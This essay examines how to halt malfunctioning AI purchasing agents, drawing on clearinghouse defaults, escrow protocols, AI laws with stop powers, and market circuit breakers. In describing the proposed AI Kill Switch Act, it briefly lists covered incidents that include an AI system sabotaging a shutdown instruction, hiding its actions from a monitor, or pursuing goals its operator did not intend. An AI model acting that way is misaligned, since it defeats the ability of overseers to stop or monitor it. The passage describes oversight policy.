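Trouble usually starts with a margin call. Prices move against a member, the clearinghouse demands more collateral, and the member doesn't pay. The clearinghouse can then declare the member in default and cut off its trading. CPMI-IOSCO's *Central counterparty default management auctions* (2020), a paper by two international groups of central banks and securities regulators, describes what usually follows. (A central counterparty, or CCP, is a clearinghouse that becomes a party to the trades.)

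The clearinghouse first hedges by making new trades that gain value when the failed member's positions lose value. This limits the loss and makes the positions less risky to bid for. But traders who notice the unusual orders may guess what has happened and move prices against the clearinghouse.

The failed member may also have traded for clients who did nothing wrong. The clearinghouse tries to transfer their positions to a healthy member so the clients can carry on.

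The clearinghouse can then auction the remaining positions, whole or in smaller lots that more bidders can afford. Inviting more bidders should improve the price, but it also makes a leak more likely. Some clearinghouses ask each bidder for both a price to buy the positions and a price to sell them, which hides the direction of the failed member's bet. If no acceptable bid arrives, the clearinghouse can hold another auction or use other tools.

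### Who pays for a loss of 100

Suppose the clearinghouse loses 100 in closing out a failed member's positions. It draws on several sources in a fixed order.

| Source | Pays | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The failed member's margin | 60 | 40 |
| The failed member's share of the default fund | 10 | 30 |
| The clearinghouse's own capital | 5 | 25 |
| The surviving members' shares of the default fund | 25 | 0 |

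If the loss had been 70 or less, only the failed member would have paid. The clearinghouse's capital is used before the survivors' money, so the clearinghouse loses some of its own money if it sets margins too low. In this example, though, the survivors lose five times as much as the clearinghouse, which set the margin.

The survivors also have to refill the fund. This gives them a reason to bid well, since lowering the loss to 90 at auction would cut their bill from 25 to 15. Each of them might still prefer to leave the bidding to the others.

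### Lehman Brothers in 2008

The London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet declared two Lehman companies in default at 9:15 on September 15, 2008, and immediately cut off their trading and payments. By 9:40, traders on loan from member banks had begun hedging, according to de Terán (2008).

Lehman had 66,390 swaps at LCH, all of them contracts to exchange interest payments. The payments were calculated on a total of $9 trillion, though the possible loss was far smaller. On September 23, LCH.Clearnet (2008) reported that its risk from the default had fallen by more than 90%. Between September 24 and October 3, it auctioned the hedged swaps in five portfolios, one for each currency (LCH.Clearnet, *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved*, 2008). Closing out the swaps used about a third of Lehman's margin, according to the Bank for International Settlements article *Two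 defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). Neither LCH nor its other members lost anything.

LCH had arranged much of the auction years earlier. Banks that joined its swap service had to promise to lend traders for hedging and to take on a failed member's positions, and they had rehearsed the process. LCH did not need the default fund because the margin covered the losses.

Lehman's futures were more difficult. Some clients' positions were mixed with Lehman's own, so LCH didn't know which ones to transfer. Lehman's traders weren't answering their phones, and on Monday night LCH received coded printouts instead of usable digital records. It lost about 36 hours. Its chief executive, Roger Liddell, said that if LCH's business had been less diverse, it would probably have had to close out everything, leaving many clients unprotected against price changes. A clearinghouse for agents would have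 the same trouble telling positions apart if a deployer put all its customers' orders through one account.

### Nasdaq Clearing in 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, was the only individual among the members of Nasdaq Clearing's commodities service in Sweden. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On September 10, 2018, it widened by 5.56 euros per megawatt-hour. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) reports that the largest daily change since 2011 had been 1.60 euros and that the margin model covered changes of up to about 4 euros. Aas could not pay the margin call in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

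Nasdaq feared that an open sale would move the market, so it invited only four of its 166 commodities members to bid. The resulting sale left a loss of 114 million euros that Aas's collateral didn't cover. Nasdaq's capital covered 7 million, and the members' default fund covered the other 107 million, about two-thirds of the fund. On Thursday, Nasdaq told the members, who included local governments and the companies they owned, to refill the fund by Monday. The members ultimately lost much less, 250 to 350 million kronor (roughly 25 to 35 million euros) by Nasdaq's account, partly because Nasdaq paid them about 20 million euros.

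The default fund kept the clearinghouse running and protected the traders on the other side of Aas's bets. But firms that had nothing to do with those bets paid because his margin was too low. BIS points out that Nasdaq had halved Aas's margin because it assumed German and Nordic prices would move together. Nasdaq also hadn't charged him extra for holding a large share of a shrinking market. Finansinspektionen found that Nasdaq had set the same minimum capital for every member in a category, regardless of the size of the member's positions. It fined Nasdaq 300 million kronor, which Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), an administrative appeal court, reduced to 250 million.

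The auction did not remove all the risk either. The winner didn't take over Aas's contracts but signed new ones with Nasdaq that roughly offset them. Nasdaq held both sets until June 2019 and was still exposed to price changes because their terms and payment dates differed. Lehman's portfolio was far larger but fairly balanced, and it was part of an even larger market. An auction's success seems to depend less on the size of the failure than on how many other firms want the portfolio.

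A smaller case in South Korea is closer to a failure caused by a runaway agent. In December 2013 a small broker defaulted because of a trading error, and the surviving members of its clearinghouse paid more than $40 million to refill the default fund, according to BIS's *CCP failures* (2018).

### A clearinghouse for tomato orders

The members of a clearinghouse for agents would have to be sponsors, firms that accept responsibility for what one or more agents buy. Agents could not be members because, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes, nobody can sue an agent. The wholesaler could sponsor its own agent, while a bank or a company such as Meta could sponsor consumers' agents.

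The margin should depend on how much an unwanted purchase loses in value. If unwanted tomatoes resell for 30% of their price, the clearinghouse requires a 70% margin on every order it guarantees. A wholesaler that has posted 8,400 euros can then have 12,000 euros' worth of unsettled orders. In the loop, its agent reaches that limit after 30 orders, or one minute, and the clearinghouse refuses to guarantee the next one. The clearinghouse doesn't have to decide whether the orders are a mistake. A seller could still accept the next order at its own risk.

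The clearinghouse would have to check the margin before guaranteeing each order. If it checked only every ten minutes, the agent could order 120,000 euros' worth of tomatoes between checks, and the wholesaler would have to post 84,000 euros in margin. Limiting the agent to one order a minute would reduce the margin to 2,800 euros, so sponsors would have a financial reason to slow their agents down.

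Delayed settlement would give the wholesaler time to cancel. Suppose a purchase becomes final only when the seller dispatches the goods, and the first trucks leave at six. An employee who arrives at five and finds 30 orders can cancel 29 of them, perhaps for a small packing fee. The sellers can accept the delay because the clearinghouse guarantees payment for whatever they dispatch.

If the wholesaler went bankrupt after ten of the 30 lots had left, the clearinghouse would cancel the other 20 and pay the sellers 4,000 euros for the ten. It would then auction the ten lots of tomatoes for about 1,200 euros and cover the 2,800-euro loss from the wholesaler's margin, so other sponsors would pay nothing.

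Transferring an unfinished purchase would be harder than transferring a swap. Suppose a company that runs purchasing agents for 500 shops fails, and one shop's agent has ordered tomatoes but hasn't booked a truck. Another company's agent could complete the purchase if it had the order, a record of what the shop had paid, the shop's spending limits and the shop's permission, given in advance, to act for it. Without a full record, the new agent might order the tomatoes again.

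### Purchases that nobody else wants

The clearinghouse may be able to resell the tomatoes by morning, but it can't resell a plane ticket in someone's name or a plumber's visit to someone's kitchen. If a purchase can't be resold at all, the clearinghouse needs margin equal to the full price. The buyer then has to put up all the money in advance, so clearing loses most of its advantage over holding the payment until delivery.

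Netting also works poorly for shoppers. A trader who has bought 1,000 identical contracts and sold 990 needs margin for roughly ten. A shopping agent that buys running shoes almost never sells any, so it usually has no sales to subtract from its purchases. Hedging fails too, because no contract gains value when an agent orders twelve pairs instead of one. A clearinghouse would suit agents that trade standard goods in volume, such as computing time, electricity or graded vegetables.

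### Escrow schemes from 2025 and 2026

For other purchases, most recent proposals use escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. In 2025 Coinbase and Shopify released the Commerce Payments Protocol, which does this with stablecoins on a blockchain. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) builds on it to coordinate the buyer's money with the seller's system for reserving stock.

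Suppose a seller reserves a lot of tomatoes until 6:00. Under the escrow rules, the escrow might hold the buyer's money until 5:59, and the seller might have to commit to the sale by 5:53. The six-minute gap allows for slow computers and blockchains, so that the buyer can't take the money back just after the seller has committed the goods. The buyer can reclaim the money on its own only after 5:59. To cancel before then, it needs the escrow's operator to void the payment. The seller could still commit to the sale at 3:01, so escrow helps with the loop only if sellers wait.

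The protocol includes a kill switch that can pause new deposits and payouts for one seller or for the whole system. Nobody can pause a buyer's right to reclaim money after the deadline, so a false halt can't trap the buyer's money. Refunds after a sale come first from the seller's account, then from a reserve kept back from its earlier sales, then from proceeds it hasn't yet received, and finally from the operator's pool, an order much like a clearinghouse's. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have published a design but no measurements from a working system.

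They also identify a problem that would affect the tomato clearinghouse. Suppose a seller has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit. A hundred simultaneous offers of $1,000 each could all pass the check, because each one alone fits within the remaining $10,000. The system therefore has to count each offer against the limit as soon as it issues that offer.

Escrow protects less when an agent must spend the money before anyone can check the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The user puts the agent's $2 fee in escrow and pays an underwriter a $0.20 premium to insure the $10. The agent's operator posts $1 of collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter reimburses the user. If the deal is canceled before the $10 is released, the operator gets its collateral back. Such insurance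 can cover a one-off job that no one could auction, but the underwriter has to price a risk it may never have seen before.

Someone also has to decide when to release the money. A missed margin call is easy to recognize, but a buyer and a seller may disagree about whether the tomatoes were ripe. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) argues that escrow is not clearing because someone must first decide whether each side kept its promise and who is responsible if not. *TessPay* (2026) would release the money only once the escrow program receives the required proof. Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol (not to be confused with OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol) lets another AI agent judge the work. *SoK* (2026) warns that a seller could bribe such an evaluator or secretly control it.

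Even an honest evaluator would not stop the tomato loop. The sellers would deliver what the agent had ordered, so the evaluator would approve all 300 payments.

### Small buyers and shared failures

Margin can exclude small principals. A shop with little cash may be unable to leave 8,400 euros idle, even if its agent has never made a mistake. A sponsor could post the margin for a fee, but the sponsor would then decide which shops could use agents. A high flat minimum would be worse, because it would keep small shops out without limiting what large ones could lose, just as Nasdaq's rule failed to limit what Aas could lose.

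A sponsor with 1,000 such agents might argue that they won't all fail at once, and post margin for only 50 of them, or 420,000 euros. The discount on Aas's margin was based on similar reasoning, which relied on a pattern that broke down. If a faulty model update sent all 1,000 agents into the loop on the same night, the loss would be 8.4 million euros, and the default fund and the clearinghouse would have to cover nearly 8 million of it. The loss would probably be even larger, because that many unwanted tomatoes would be unlikely to sell for 30% of their price.

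A clearinghouse that runs out of money can bring down the market it was supposed to protect. The BIS counted three clearinghouse failures in the 50 years to 2018. The clearinghouse that failed in Hong Kong in 1987 stayed closed for four days until the government rescued it with HK$1 billion. A clearinghouse can also declare a member in default by mistake. It can then restore the member's access in seconds, but it can't easily take back positions it has auctioned.

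Escrow can also concentrate risk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that every job on the Agent Commerce Protocol settles through a single escrow contract. A fault in that contract could hold up payment for all of them, and Circle could do the same by freezing the stablecoins the contract holds.

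## The regulator

A regulator can order any firm in its jurisdiction to stop, even one that has no contract with the agent or its principal. A clearinghouse can stop only the deals it guarantees, and an escrow operator can hold back only the money it has received. The regulator also has no sales of its own to protect, unlike Amazon when it blocks a rival's shopping assistant. But it handles no orders or payments, so it mostly depends on firms to tell it when something has gone wrong.

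### Emergency powers in financial markets

The SEC's emergency powers come from section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it. It can also halt all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but only after the President confirms that he or she does not disapprove. In an emergency, it can change or suspend market rules for up to 30 days.

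The SEC regularly suspends individual stocks, mostly those of small companies with doubtful disclosures. It changes market rules by emergency order far less often. It first did so in September 2001, to make it easier for companies to buy back their own shares when the exchanges reopened after the terrorist attacks. The exchanges had closed without an SEC order. In September 2008 the SEC banned short selling in 799 financial stocks for about three weeks. By the end of that year its chairman, Christopher Cox, had concluded that the ban's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

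The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, can direct an exchange to do whatever the CFTC thinks necessary to restore orderly trading in an emergency. It used this power only a handful of times in its first fifty years. President Carter announced an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union on Friday, January 4, 1980, and the CFTC had the weekend to decide how to respond. It suspended trading in grain futures for the following Monday and Tuesday.

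Exchanges stop trading much more often and much faster than regulators do. On August 24, 2015, automatic rules paused trading in individual American stocks and funds 1,278 times. Knight's faulty router ran for about 45 minutes without the SEC stepping in, and the agency fined the firm more than a year later. Neither the SEC nor the CFTC could stop the tomato loop, because a crate of tomatoes for delivery isn't a security or a futures contract.

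### What AI laws let an authority stop

Few laws on AI fill that gap. Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements, and most of those deal with a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content, but the AI system keeps running for everyone else.

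Of the forty AI laws in the survey, only the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. None of the forty covers the servers on which an agent's program runs, the computing hardware or the power supply. If the wholesaler's agent ran out of control on a rented server, none of these laws would let an authority order the cloud company to shut that server down.

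The EU AI Act leaves the stop button to private parties, but it gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, the kind that developers rent out for many uses. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, such a measure would affect every customer who uses the model, as Anthropic's withdrawal in June did.

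Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency demand an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer, provider or user that receives the demand must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law spreads the power across the government without setting up a body to use it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

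Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act on a risk of serious harm before any incident.

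The trigger is weak in many of these laws, because the regulated firm often decides whether it has occurred. Korea's test of imminent harm is one of the few that doesn't depend on the firm's judgment or on proof that the firm broke a rule. But it covers only physical danger, so a Korean agency couldn't use it against an agent that was bankrupting its owner.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable law, but two members of Congress have proposed one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text its sponsor released, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others as a service, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The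 bill would therefore cover a large developer that rents a model to the wholesaler, but not the wholesaler.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, or another proportionate measure, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the SEC or the Federal Reserve, even if the order would stop agents that trade or make payments.

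Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the definition of loss of control sets no minimum amount of harm. A lawyer could argue that an agent buying 300 lots of unwanted tomatoes fits it, although the proportionality requirement should prevent the Secretary from shutting down a whole model over one wholesaler's mistake.

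Government action under the bill would also come late. If a faulty update put 1,000 such agents into the loop, and the tomatoes resold for 30% of their price, losses could pass $100 million in about 15 minutes. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident. Its own staff would have to stop the agents long before the Secretary finished any consultations.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify that it had. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court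 within 60 days of the order.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917, with the Republican Nathaniel Moran as its only cosponsor. It had gone no further than a House subcommittee when Perez described it in October.

| Power | Who may use it | Trigger | Could it stop the tomato loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | Only by restricting the model for its other users too, and only if the model is causing the loop |
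| Korea's informatization law, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No, because the harm is financial |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Competent state agencies | Serious incident | Only if the agency regards the loss as serious |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Covered incident | Perhaps, by suspending the wholesaler's account with a large developer |

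### How people have stopped AI systems so far

The 1,213 incidents Perez examined also give some idea of how much regulators contribute in practice. They come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had set beforehand. Perez then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

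An incident counted as stopped only if someone or something interrupted the system's operation. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count. The 241 incidents that meet this standard, about a fifth of the total, break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or other executive authority | 58 |
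| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off the system | 34 |
| An automatic stop inside the system | 32 |

Regulators and other executive authorities accounted for almost a quarter of the stops, well ahead of the automatic switches that most people probably imagine when they hear "kill switch". In 2021, for example, California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars.

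Perez also asked what was missing in the 632 unstopped cases where a stop was possible but nobody had the means or authority to carry it out. For economic harms, legal authority was missing in 128 cases and technology in 11. For agentic systems, technology was missing more often, in 30 cases compared with 5 for legal authority.

A faulty purchasing agent belongs to both groups, so the two results support opposite conclusions. The second may apply less well to purchasing agents, because 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Stopping a car safely in traffic is harder than refusing an order for tomatoes. Still, six cases are too few to show whether lawmakers should first give regulators more authority or require firms to build better switches.

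The classification was also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases that the models had agreed on and changed the classification in five. The overall finding that authority was missing more often than technology depends partly on a rule that treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Recoding the 78 disputed cases that this rule settled could lower the share of legal gaps from 80% to 68%. The rule matters less for agents, because few of these cases involved agents.

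### The Bank of England's question

The Bank of England has considered a broader switch, for faults that affect a whole market. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, expected risks from AI to grow, perhaps rapidly. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

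Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said at a European Central Bank conference in June that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). If many agents reacted to the same event in the same way, they could make a market fall faster. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown".

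The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on experiments with simulated markets, to find out which features of agents make them move as a herd. The results would help answer Breeden's question. If most of the herding came from agents built on one model, stopping those agents might be enough. Halting all trading would also shut out human traders who might have bought at the lower price and slowed the fall.

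Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote in September that society needs to keep the ability to intervene in increasingly autonomous models. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) presented this as a demand for a kill switch. The passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) are more cautious. Bailey called for rigorous testing before and after a model's release to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". Formal regulation might follow, but he did not think it was the right place to start.

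Starting with tests makes sense, since a legal power to press a switch is little use if the switch doesn't work. But tests can't determine who may press it. In June, Anthropic clearly could switch off its models, but it spent an afternoon disagreeing with officials about whether it should.

### Why public halts tend to be late and broad

Even aviation regulators, who are among the most experienced, need days to act. The second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX happened on March 10, 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe's regulator on March 12 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on March 13. They acted before investigators had established the cause, which is quick for a public authority, but three days is far too long to wait when a purchasing agent has to be stopped.

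Poor information can also make an order too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another to the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A regulator that knows only that "AI agents are buying too much food" might similarly stop thousands of agents that work properly.

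Better reporting would help only if someone were ready to act on it. California and New York require developers to report an AI incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the receiving authority should do with the report.

Political misuse is harder to prevent, because a government can usually describe its purpose as safety or security. China's rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct illegal content, and Perez observes that China built its stop provisions to control information. The American government never published its June directive to Anthropic or any specific finding behind it, so outsiders could not judge whether the threat was real. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the President can dismiss, would decide whether an incident had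 occurred, and no independent body would have to agree before an order took effect.

This suggests that a regulator should rarely be the first to press the switch. It can do more by making rules in advance, as the SEC did when it required brokers to check every order. A regulator is also needed when those closer to the agent profit from leaving it on. When the online business misleads customers about prices, for example, its owner, marketplace and payment provider may all earn money from each sale.

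A regulator does not always have to stop a product completely. In 2023 the American road safety agency recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, but Tesla carried out the recall through a software update, and every car stayed on the road. A regulator could likewise require a developer to install a spending cap in a faulty agent and let the agent keep running.

### Safeguards on a public order

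Perez would let regulators order cloud companies, model hosts and the operators of gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt an agent when serious harm is imminent. The regulator would have to identify the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to other users, and give reasons for the order. It would also have to set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the regulator showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review.

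Suppose a faulty model update is making agents repeat their food orders. Under these safeguards, a regulator might tell the developer to suspend only the purchasing agents running the new version for 48 hours, citing marketplaces' reports of duplicate orders. The agents could restart once an outside tester confirmed that they could read order confirmations again.

A short time limit does little to restrain a regulator that can keep renewing the order. In the 1970s the SEC suspended trading in one Canadian company's shares for more than a year by issuing ten-day orders back to back. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the law did not allow this without new circumstances. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for review, but it sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for resuming, so a company might remain under an order long after it had fixed the fault.

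An order should also specify what state to leave the system in. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, without applying enough hand brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. But the engine had been keeping the air brakes on. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Stopping a purchasing agent is much less dangerous, but someone still has to deal with the trucks it has booked and the purchases it has half completed.

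Where people depend on an agent for essential services, Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum of those services running without it. Breeden raised the related idea that one institution could take over another's basic functions when a cyberattack disrupts them. If a regulator had to stop a bank's payments agent, such an arrangement could let people keep receiving their wages.

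The hardest choice may be who has to prove that a restart is safe. The FAA set no end date when it grounded the 737 MAX, and kept it grounded for twenty months until it had approved a repair. Under Perez's expiry rule, the regulator must instead justify each extension of a shutdown. That protects a company from an order that a government has forgotten or is abusing, but it could also let a dangerous agent restart because an agency with too few experts missed its deadline.

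## Automatic triggers and human judgement

Every halt requires deciding when to start it, how much to stop and when to end it. Each decision can be automatic or made by a person. For example, if a person orders an agent to stop and the order expires on a set date, the agent restarts automatically. In the tomato loop, a spending cap could stop the agent while everyone is asleep. In the morning, an employee could decide whether to stop the milk agent too and when buying may resume.

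### Halts for the whole market

US exchanges automatically stop trading in all shares and their options when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends the trading day.

People have to choose the trigger levels, and they have revised them several times, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) recounts. The first version, from 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. Share prices rose, and by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. The exchanges later switched to percentages, starting at 10%. On May 6, 2010, the market fell 9% and rebounded without a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered one, because the 10% trigger did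 not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash came at about 2:45. The present triggers date from 2012.

The circuit breakers that halt US stock trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% first went off in March 2020, four times in eight trading days. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, but about 5,000 options trades still went through and had to be canceled. The SEC concluded that the halts had done no apparent harm, but it could not tell whether they had calmed the market. Three came early in the morning, when prices usually swing most and then settle anyway. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed. The exchanges found no sign that traders had rushed to sell as the 7% threshold approached.

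A halt gives people time to respond, but they have to use it. On each of those days, staff from exchanges and regulators joined a conference call before the halt began and stayed on it until everything had reopened.

### Price bands and a five-second pause

Exchanges prevent trades in an individual share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for large companies, 10% for most others, and 20% for shares priced between $0.75 and $3. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the best bid stays at the top of the band for 15 seconds, or the best offer stays at the bottom for that long, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

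The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the exchange committee that runs the bands, counts 97,195 such episodes and 10,763 pauses during the year. In about eight cases out of nine, the 15-second wait was enough to avoid a pause.

The futures exchange CME used a much shorter pause on May 6, 2010. A fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts on the S&P 500 in 13 minutes, and buyers were disappearing. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. FIA reports that the gap between bids and offers soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

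The program kept selling until 2:51. The pause helped because other traders came in to buy. But after a five-second pause, the wholesaler's agent would carry on, and no other trader's order would offset the duplicates.

### Canceling trades afterwards

The five-second pause came too late for many individual shares, some of which traded for a penny. Exchanges used their discretionary power over "clearly erroneous" trades to cancel nearly 21,000 of them, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They chose the cutoff after the market had closed, canceling trades more than 60% away from the price just before the crash. An investor who had bought at half that price kept the shares, while one who had paid a third lost them.

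Nobody could have known that cutoff while trading. A trader who had bought cheaply and already resold might have the purchase canceled but still have to deliver the shares. CME Group called for uniform standards set in advance. Price bands should have made cancellations rarer, but economists at the SEC found no fewer canceled trades than under the simpler single-stock halts that the bands replaced. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* later proposed aligning the cancellation rules with the bands.

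### August 24, 2015

Rules can also work as written and make matters worse. On the morning of August 24, 2015, share prices fell sharply. Of the 1,278 trading pauses that day, 1,058 were in exchange-traded funds and similar products. Traders value such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that nearly half of the funds' underlying shares did not start trading when NYSE opened, because other safeguards held them back. With no reliable way to value the funds, traders let the funds' prices collapse.

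Another safeguard then slowed the recovery. After a pause, the exchange NYSE Arca limited how far a fund's price could move when it reopened. The trade magazine Financial Advisor reports that regulators thought these narrow limits might have caused further delays. Suppose a fund worth $50 has dropped to $30 and can rise by at most 10% at each reopening. It would need six reopenings to recover fully.

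The exchanges kept the pauses but changed how they begin and end:

- If a share has no opening trade, the band now starts from the previous day's close. Markets Media, a trade news site, reports that this cut spurious pauses by about 75%.
- Other exchanges used to be free to resume after ten minutes. Now they must normally wait until the exchange that lists the share has reopened it, and nobody may trade it without a band, under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017).
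- If buyers and sellers still don't match, the pause continues for another five minutes and the limits on the reopening price widen, according to an exchange filing on Justia (2016).

Reopening therefore depends less on a clock and more on whether the market is ready.

Exchanges will rely more on human judgement at night. Overnight trading of shares on US exchanges is due to begin on December 6, 2026. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), price bands of 20% will apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with no automatic pause. The listing exchange may halt trading in a share at its discretion, and the halt lasts for the rest of the night because more buyers and sellers will be trading in the morning.

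| Halt | What starts it | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | All US shares and their options | 15 minutes, then each exchange's reopening procedure; the next day after a 20% fall |
| Single share, daytime | 15 seconds at the edge of the band | One share on every exchange | A successful reopening on the listing exchange |
| CME on May 6, 2010 | An automatic rule on falling prices | One futures contract | Five seconds |
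| Single share, overnight | A decision by the listing exchange | One share on every exchange | The end of the night session |

### Triggers for agents

Most of these triggers measure prices, so they would not help the wholesaler, whose agent bought every lot at the market price. Many agent deals, such as a plumber's visit or a discount that two agents negotiate in private, have no public price. Even where a price exists, the damage may come from buying too much, repeating a purchase or paying the wrong party.

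Other measurements would catch the loop. Suppose the wholesaler normally buys 12 lots of tomatoes a night.

| Trigger | Lots bought before it stops the loop | Genuine purchase that would also set it off |
|---|---|---|
| A third order for the same product and quantity within ten minutes | 2 | A large purchase split among growers |
| A new order while three earlier ones have no recorded confirmation | 3 | Buying while a seller's confirmation system is down |
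| More than ten orders in a minute | 10 | A Monday restock of many products |
| More than 36 lots in a night | 36 | Stocking up for Christmas |
| A payment to an unfamiliar bank account | Doesn't stop it | A supplier that has changed banks |

The last trigger misses the loop but might catch a thief who replaces a supplier's account details with their own.

Suppose that on December 20 the agent orders 40 lots from 40 growers in two minutes, and the wholesaler wants them all. Three of the triggers go off. Little is lost if someone checks within five minutes, but if nobody checks until six, the growers may have sold their tomatoes elsewhere. The wholesaler could avoid this by raising the limit the day before, for tomatoes only and for one night.

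Combining triggers also helps. The Christmas agent records its confirmations and the looping agent doesn't, so a rule that required both rapid ordering and missing confirmations would stop only the loop. The marketplace can't see what the agent has recorded, but it could ask how many lots the buyer wants in total, although a thief's agent could lie. The Christmas agent would answer 40. The looping agent has no record of a completed order, so it would answer one, and the marketplace would know something was wrong. Simple retry code resending the order probably couldn't answer, so the marketplace could hold the order.

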